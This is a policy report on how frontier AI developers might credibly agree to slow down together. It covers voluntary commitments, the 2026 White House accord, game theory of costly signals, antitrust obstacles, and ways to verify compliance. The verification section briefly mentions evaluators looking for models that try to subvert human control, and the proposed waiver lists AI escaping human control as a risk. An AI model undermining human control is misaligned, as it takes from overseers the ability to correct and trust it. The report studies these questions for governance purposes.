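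A zero does not prove a company broke its promise, because some companies may have kept their security measures secret and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. A high score doesn't prove the promise worked either, because the company might have done the same things without it. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring system.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By late 2025, eight of the companies had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

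*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, because industries like aviation have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best parts of its competitors' frameworks would have scored 54%.

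The scores measure what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. But the wording of the frameworks gives rivals little to rely on. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one developer lowers its standards, the others may lower theirs. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

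Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. The most important example came later, in 2026, when Anthropic made its promise to hold back dangerous models conditional on having a significant lead. This record gives developers little reason to count on a rival's voluntary promise once keeping it would hurt that rival's business. It is weaker evidence about whether developers would keep a binding agreement to slow down together, which frontier developers have never made.

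### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is the latest set of voluntary commitments. President Trump signed it with Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes much of the text, each company promised four layers of control:

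- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they could help with chemical or biological attacks or hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and oversee the response.

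The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the accord, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

All six companies signed the accord on the same day, so none had to go first. But signing carried little risk, because the accord doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says it has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. It also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for their tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Of the versions Alaga and Schuett describe, the accord is closest to the voluntary one, but it doesn't commit companies to pause if a model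 fails.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that the accord's commitments go little further than existing ones. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators. It adds that the regular meetings could matter more if they let companies discuss safety without breaking competition law.

Some of the other companies have more to do under the accord. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee, and OpenAI's at 90%. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero for internal audits. If all six companies set up the four layers, their boards should at least hear about problems they might otherwise miss.

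The government's first step after the signing was to create a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which Trump announced on 4 October. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials and the companies agreed when they met on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company is late. However, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and they will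 write those standards themselves.

### Making a promise credible

A promise is easier to believe if a developer that planned to break it would not want to make it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how this could work between countries. They suppose that the United States may gain such a large lead in AI that rival states fear for their survival and consider attacking first. To prevent an attack, the United States would have to convince these states that it would not use its AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost that could make such a promise believable, and companies could use the same four. The table gives examples for an AI company.

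| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start | None, the money is gone | Delaying a model by six weeks |
| Instalment cost | Later | None, it must still pay | Funding outside evaluators for years under a fixed contract |
| Tying one's hands | Later | It pays nothing | Signing a contract with a penalty |
| Reducible cost | At the start | It gets some or all of the money back | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

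Patell and Guest think sunk costs would fail to show that a state is peaceful in the case they study. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked while it builds up its lead, so it would give up at least as much to appear peaceful.

The same problem can arise between developers. Suppose a rival doesn't know whether a developer has stag hunt payoffs and would keep a mutual promise, or has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and would break it. Persuading the rival to slow down raises the honest developer's payoff from 4 to 8 and the cheat's from 4 to 10. The honest developer would give up at most 4 points to win the rival's trust and the cheat up to 6, so the cheat would match any sacrifice the honest developer is willing to make. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

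A sunk cost can make a promise to slow down credible if both developers know they are in a stag hunt. Suppose one of them gives up 3 points before they choose whether to race or slow down. If it then races, it gets at most 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 or more it would have got by keeping the points and racing. Giving up the points makes sense only if it intends to slow down and expects its rival to do the same, which would leave it with 8 − 3 = 5. A rival that follows this reasoning will slow down too.

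Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by six weeks is a sunk cost of this kind. Only rivals who already believe that Anthropic has little to gain from racing alone can take the delay as a sign that it would keep a mutual promise. The signal is also weaker than it looks, because the delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

Tying one's hands is more promising, because a developer loses something only if it breaks its promise. The simplest way is to make the promise in public, so that breaking it would damage the developer's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain a country with an overwhelming lead. Its voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign rival, and it might no longer need other countries' goodwill.

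Reputation does not seem to restrain AI companies much either. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, the year it weakened its best-known safety promise. Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers, though the promise may have mattered more to its staff.

A legal penalty is more reliable than reputation if it is large enough. In California, a large developer that violates its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

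Reducible costs have the advantage that the developer has already handed over the money. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could place assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them and return them only if the country kept its promise. Developers could do the same. Suppose each deposits 3 points and gets them back if it slows down. If only one races, its deposit goes to the other, and if both race, both lose their deposits. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs become:

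| Developer's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Race | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

Slowing down is now better whatever the rival does, as it would be with any deposit of more than 2 points. If the third party kept a lone racer's deposit instead of passing it on, a deposit of 3 points would still turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, with a confidence threshold of 50%. In either case, the third party must be able to find out who raced, and developers must trust it to judge fairly. A developer that would receive its rival's deposit could also profit from a false accusation.

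A large deposit might later become too small. Patell and Guest warn that sums that seem enormous today could seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. If the payoff from racing alone rose from 10 to 20, the deposit would have to exceed 12 points instead of 2. Developers could deposit their own shares, which would become more valuable as AI did, but the gains from racing might grow even faster.

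Intentions can change too. Patell and Guest point out that a government may sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or become more aggressive as it gets close to dominance. A developer can also replace its chief executive, or change its mind when it discovers how far ahead its newest model is. A costly signal made in 2026 is only limited evidence of what the company will do in 2028, unless breaking the promise would still hurt the company then.

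## Does competition law forbid developers to slow down together?

In the United States, a developer may slow down on its own, and developers may share a good deal of safety information. But a private agreement to slow down together would probably violate antitrust (competition) law. The law is a particular obstacle to contracts with penalties and to agreements that take effect once everyone has signed. These arrangements do the most to make promises credible, but they also give a court clear proof that competitors have agreed on something.

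### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only when two or more parties agree. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its next model in November, and OpenAI could lawfully have copied the delay if it had decided to independently.

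Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se", and a plaintiff only has to prove that they exist. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harms to competition against the benefits. Defendants usually win rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test often decides the result.

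An agreement to slow AI development resembles an output restriction. Customers could still buy as much access to current models as they wanted, but better models would reach them later than they would under competition. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a limit on the quality or pace of production like a limit on quantity. The Justice Department made a similar argument in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was illegal in itself.

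Developers could argue for the rule of reason, because courts reserve the stricter test for practices they know well and no court has ever judged a pact to slow down AI. That argument might succeed, but it would help them less than it seems, because courts limit what the parties can weigh under that rule.

### Why a safety motive may not be a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and that people would die in unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that whether competition is good for the public is a question for Congress.

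AI developers who want to slow down together say that racing leads everyone to neglect safety, which is much the same argument the engineers made. In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held that their boycott was illegal in itself.

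A better defence is that an agreement improves the product, because customers value safe models. This defence fits agreements to test models jointly better than agreements to slow down. It also doesn't address most of the danger, since the victims of an AI attack on a hospital may not be customers of the company whose model carried it out. A court might still allow an agreement that clearly prevented a catastrophe, but developers would have no precedent to rely on.

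A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the harm it caused, and the plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved. If a slowdown made $10 billion worth of subscriptions 5% less valuable, the harm would be $500 million and the damages $1.5 billion, about as much revenue as Anthropic would lose if its next model came out six weeks late. The government can also prosecute. The usual maximum fine for a company, $100 million, is less than a day's revenue for Anthropic, but executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for price-fixing and similar cartels.

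In the two-developer game, the legal risk lowers the payoff from slowing down together under an agreement, just as delayed medical and economic benefits lower it for a country. Each developer then needs to be more confident that the other will slow down before it does so itself, and a large enough risk turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Developers can avoid the risk by slowing down without an agreement, but then each has less reason to expect the other to slow down.

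### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest

The table ranks four kinds of cooperation, from the safest to the most dangerous legally.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings, such as security flaws and incidents | Low | Revealing release dates, costs or training plans |
| Common tests and standards | Low to moderate | Shutting out smaller rivals |
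| Agreed capability checkpoints | High | Promising to stop work until a model passes |
| Agreed limits on compute or pace | Highest | Having no purpose except to slow everyone down |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that policy a useful template for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, misuse and defences, but not for discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development. The two subjects overlap, because a developer that warns its rivals that its unreleased model can break into banks also reveals how advanced the model is.

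Shared tests are fairly safe legally if each developer remains free to decide what to do with the results. The legal risk rises when large companies design a test that small ones can't afford to take, or agree to boycott anyone who fails it.

A checkpoint goes further. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would need certain alignment certificates before its developer could continue training or release it. Any company can put such a rule in its own safety policy, but the legal trouble starts when it promises its competitors to obey it. Letting a mutual auditor decide, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, does not solve this, because the developers would still have agreed with each other to obey the auditor. Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because each company can invite them on its own.

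Agreements to restrict training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI in AI research are the most exposed to challenge under competition law. The firm contrasts an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research agreement is much easier to defend, but it would not directly slow AI development.

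### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

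The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They allege that Amodei's essay was an offer, which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to the July statement on pacing.

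The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which they also treat as proof of intent. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs object that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is the principle of the engineers' case. The plaintiffs do not say that the safety fears are fake. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).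 The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since 1961, so they could hardly argue otherwise.

The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove an agreement than to state the principle. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Executives can praise a proposal without committing their companies to it. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay, and OpenAI's pause that month followed its own security incident. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would have been without the alleged pact. Lehane's remark may be their most useful evidence because it could help the case go ahead, and they could then demand records of what the companies discussed in those weeks.

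No ruling has been reported so far. The case was filed less than three months ago, and federal courts often take longer than that to decide whether a case like this can proceed.

Even if the suit fails, a developer that publicly pledges to slow down if its rivals do takes some legal risk, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it accused Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled.

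### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, by issuing a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption before starting work. The two views are compatible because much of the safety work Altman wants to begin is already fairly safe legally, whereas Amodei also wants developers to coordinate their pace. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

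The phrase in Koenig's title comes from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He thinks large AI companies want rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow and permission to stop competing with each other. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was speaking personally. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about rules written "behind an antitrust waiver".

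Ferguson's charge applies better to costly regulation than to a slowdown. If only the leading developers slow down, smaller ones get a chance to catch up. The leaders gain protection only if the limit also binds the companies behind them, or if the leaders use their talks to agree on other things, such as prices.

Officials from both parties think existing law leaves enough room for developers to work together on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. But Kanter also said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, so his assurance about cooperation is of little help to someone who believes that safety requires a joint slowdown.

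Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. That expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can withdraw outdated guidance. A third wanted advance regulation of AI instead of cooperation between companies.

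Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. Such talks could help developers share findings and design tests, but without an exemption or a law, an agreed limit on pace would remain as exposed to antitrust challenge as it is now.

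### Legal protection without a new law

The antitrust agencies could help most quickly. The Justice Department is considering new guidance on AI safety, and a company can already ask it for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the pandemic in 2020, the two agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A favourable letter would make it safer to share findings or run joint tests. Courts may find the letter persuasive, but it doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, and a later administration can reverse the department's position.

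The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers some protection against private plaintiffs. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of triple damages. Developers could use the Act to build safety tests together. However, it does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, except where this is necessary to protect the venture's secrets. It therefore excludes a promise to slow down capability research, which would be the main term of a pacing agreement.

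A government can also organise the agreement itself, but informal encouragement is not enough to protect developers from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. By the same reasoning, the White House accord of September 2026 would not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pace of development.

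Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act within a voluntary agreement sponsored by the president. The agreement must serve national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate the supply of masks, ventilators and other medical goods.

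A slowdown might qualify if the government found that unrestrained development threatened national defence. This would be a new use of the section, which governments have mainly used to increase or share supplies. Companies would be protected only for actions within the approved plan. The larger obstacle is political, since the president, who would have to sponsor the agreement, has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

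### The proposed waiver

Members of both parties had drafted an exemption before Amodei asked for one. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, submitted his in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a very similar amendment (*Congressional Record*, 13 July 2026).

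Both drafts would let companies exchange information to reduce specified risks. These include AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these outcomes. Companies could also coordinate to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they first told the attorney general in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

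Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI found that their next models could take down power grids, and wanted to delay them together by six weeks. Once they had described the danger and the planned delay to the attorney general, they could start without waiting for approval. If subscribers sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of their cooperation served a purpose other than addressing the danger.

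That could be hard to prove. Amodei wants to slow down safely while keeping ahead of China, and a plaintiff could present the second aim as a separate purpose. Companies also gain commercially from almost any delay that spares them the expense of racing. Another weakness is that the wording exempts exchanges of "information or assistance" for the purpose of coordinating a delay, without plainly stating that the delay itself is lawful. The requirement to give notice of a "coordinated delay" suggests that Congress would mean to protect it, but a hostile court could read the exemption more narrowly.

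Latta's version would protect companies less than the Senate's. Companies would also have to notify the FTC, and they would lose the exemption if either agency decided that they were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. A new administration could therefore withdraw the exemption from an agreement that its predecessor had tolerated. But the power to withdraw it also gives the public some protection against a cartel that merely claims to be about safety.

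Both drafts keep the companies' notices secret. This protects trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities, but a notice would not create common knowledge among developers outside the agreement. The government could address this by publishing a summary of the risk, though the drafts would have to change to allow it.

The exemption has made little progress. Senators had secured a place for it in the defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). But a Senate vote to begin debating the bill failed on 14 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Schiff and Banks then introduced their proposal separately as the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July. A House version with five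 Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors followed the same day.

Other lawmakers doubt that the largest companies should get such help (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Schiff. But incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and may not want to be seen granting them favours.

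### A law that makes agreement unnecessary

If a law required every developer to slow down, the developers would not need to agree to do so, and they could lobby for the law together. The law would protect them from competition claims more strongly than a waiver would, and it would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. If companies privately agreed to go further than it required, they would still risk breaking competition law.

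No such law is close to passing. The main federal proposal for frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, would require them to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and give independent verifiers access. None of these requirements would limit how fast they can develop AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

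A state could act first, since federal antitrust law generally does not apply to conduct that a state clearly requires and actively supervises. But Obernolte's wider package would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models.

### The European Union

An American waiver would not protect developers from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements that affect competition there, wherever the companies are based. It explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development", so a pact to slow AI is an even more obvious target than under the Sherman Act. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

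In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike this agreement, one among AI developers to slow down would aim to reduce harm, but it too would restrict competition in developing technology.

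Article 101 allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Developers could argue that safer AI is progress, but they would have to show that nothing less than a joint slowdown would achieve it, which is difficult while each can slow down alone. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on questions that no earlier case has settled, but its answer would not bind the European courts.

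## How can a slowdown be checked, and what does the checking cost?

Developers that slow down under an agreement or a law still need to know whether their rivals are complying. Outsiders can check by working inside the companies, auditing their computing power, tracking chips or taking measurements at data centres. The checks that reveal the most about compliance also expose the most secrets, and a well-hidden project might escape all of them.

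### Why early detection matters

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races alone gets 10 points and one that slows alone gets 0. These payoffs assume that nobody catches the cheat in time to respond. Suppose instead that the honest developer finds out after a quarter of the period and races from then on. If the payoffs build up evenly, each developer gets a quarter of its original payoff plus three-quarters of the 4 points it gets when both race:

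Slowing alone: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3

Racing alone: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5

Racing alone now yields 5.5 points, less than the 8 from slowing together, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The confidence threshold is (4 − 3) / ((8 − 5.5) + (4 − 3)), or about 0.29, so a developer does better to slow if it thinks its rival is more than about 29% likely to do the same. Nobody has to fine a developer that cheats, because it loses enough when its rival stops holding back.

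| Share of the period before detection | Slowing alone | Racing alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 11% |
| 25% | 3 | 5.5 | 29% |
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 67% |
| 75% | 1 | 8.5 | no level is enough |

Detection can end the dilemma only if it comes within the first two-thirds of the slowdown, which is eight months for a year-long slowdown and four weeks for a six-week one. In practice it would have to come sooner, because a developer that cheats keeps its lead when its rival starts racing again. If it had used the time for recursive self-improvement, its rival might find it impossible to catch up.

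Detection also has to be likely. If inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting cheating after a quarter of the period, and otherwise never detect it, the threshold rises from 29% to 50%. If they have a 50% chance, the threshold rises to 91%.

The table below compares five ways of checking.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
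| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains, tests and uses its models | Whatever the company withholds, and projects elsewhere | In use, with limits | Research methods and unreleased models |
| Whole-lab inspection | Whether staff are doing prohibited research or training | Undeclared sites | Needs no new technology, but untried between states | Almost everything, to a rival government |
| Compute audits | How much computing power goes to training, research and customers | Permitted work that secretly helps training | Feasible with company records | The size and use of a company's computing power |
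| Chip and data-centre accounting | Who owns the chips and where they are | What the chips are doing, and small sites | Partial | Sales records and locations |
| Hardware and cryptographic proofs | Whether a data centre did the work its owner declared | Undeclared sites | Mostly designs | Very little, if they work |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. On 15 October, a month after he promised to admit them, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow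 redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the evidence itself, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercially sensitive details of its computing power and training. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

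METR had already done something similar under a separate arrangement, when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That review took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings twelve weeks after starting work. If a similar review were the only check on a year-long slowdown, and a developer began cheating on the day the review started, its rivals would not find out for just under a quarter of the slowdown, or almost half of a six-month one.

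Those rivals would also have to take METR's word for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster (quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, but the rivals who most need the evidence are also the ones Anthropic has most reason to keep it from. An evaluator that works inside several companies could partly solve this by telling each of them whether the others are complying, without passing on the evidence.

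METR's estimate was also too imprecise to enforce a limit on the pace of progress. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If developers had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times their former pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. A limit on something evaluators can count, such as the computing power used for training, is easier to check.

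Safety is even harder to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator could confirm that a developer had paused for six weeks, but might not be able to confirm that its model was safe enough for the pause to end.

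### How OpenAI's access compares

Altman pledged the same employee-like access as Amodei on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models.

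*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can examine OpenAI's models. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of the company's alignment tests. OpenAI must approve the staff beforehand and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce acknowledges that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

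Apollo Research will have more time. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, and they are allowed to explain the limits of their work publicly. But they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI also chooses which employees they speak to. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it had proposed.

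Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The most serious restriction for verifying a slowdown may be that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A developer that broke a limit on training would probably do so first with such a model. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a rival deciding whether to keep slowing down would not see them.

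### The comparison with banks

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience, he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people with employee-level access to miss things because they will have as many documents to read as an employee does.

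Hiring more assessors is easier than securing their access and independence. American bank examiners work for a regulator with a legal right to the bank's records, and the bank cannot choose its examiners or edit their reports. METR and Transluce depend on terms they negotiated with the companies they assess. However, bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, while METR can publish. Publishing makes METR more useful to rivals and the public, but gives companies a stronger reason to restrict what it sees.

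Giving inspectors access does not guarantee that anyone will fix the problems they find. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings unresolved. Checks on a slowdown would also achieve little if evaluators reported a violation and nobody responded.

### Auditing computing power

A limit could require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to external inference (running finished models for outside customers). The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors with extensive internal access confirm that the claimed customer use is real. The auditors could compare records of chip activity with customers' bills. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

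A company's chips can help train its next model even when the company uses them exactly as it claims. For example, a friendly outside firm could buy access to a developer's current model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back, while the records would show a paying customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data, so auditors would have to trace data as well as chips. A developer could also stockpile training data before the limit took effect.

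Some limits need more judgement to audit, such as a rule that developers use only older models for AI research, because auditors would have to decide which uses counted as research. An engineer might ask a new model to repair software that both serves customers and prepares training data. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such cases with practice. For safety research, it suggests making companies publish nearly all their code and results, so that a company secretly using its safety research time to improve its models would have to share the improvements with competitors.

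Small reporting errors matter when a company has many chips. If a company had a million chips and misreported 1% of their use, it would have 10,000 chips for secret training. An undeclared data centre of that size is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find.

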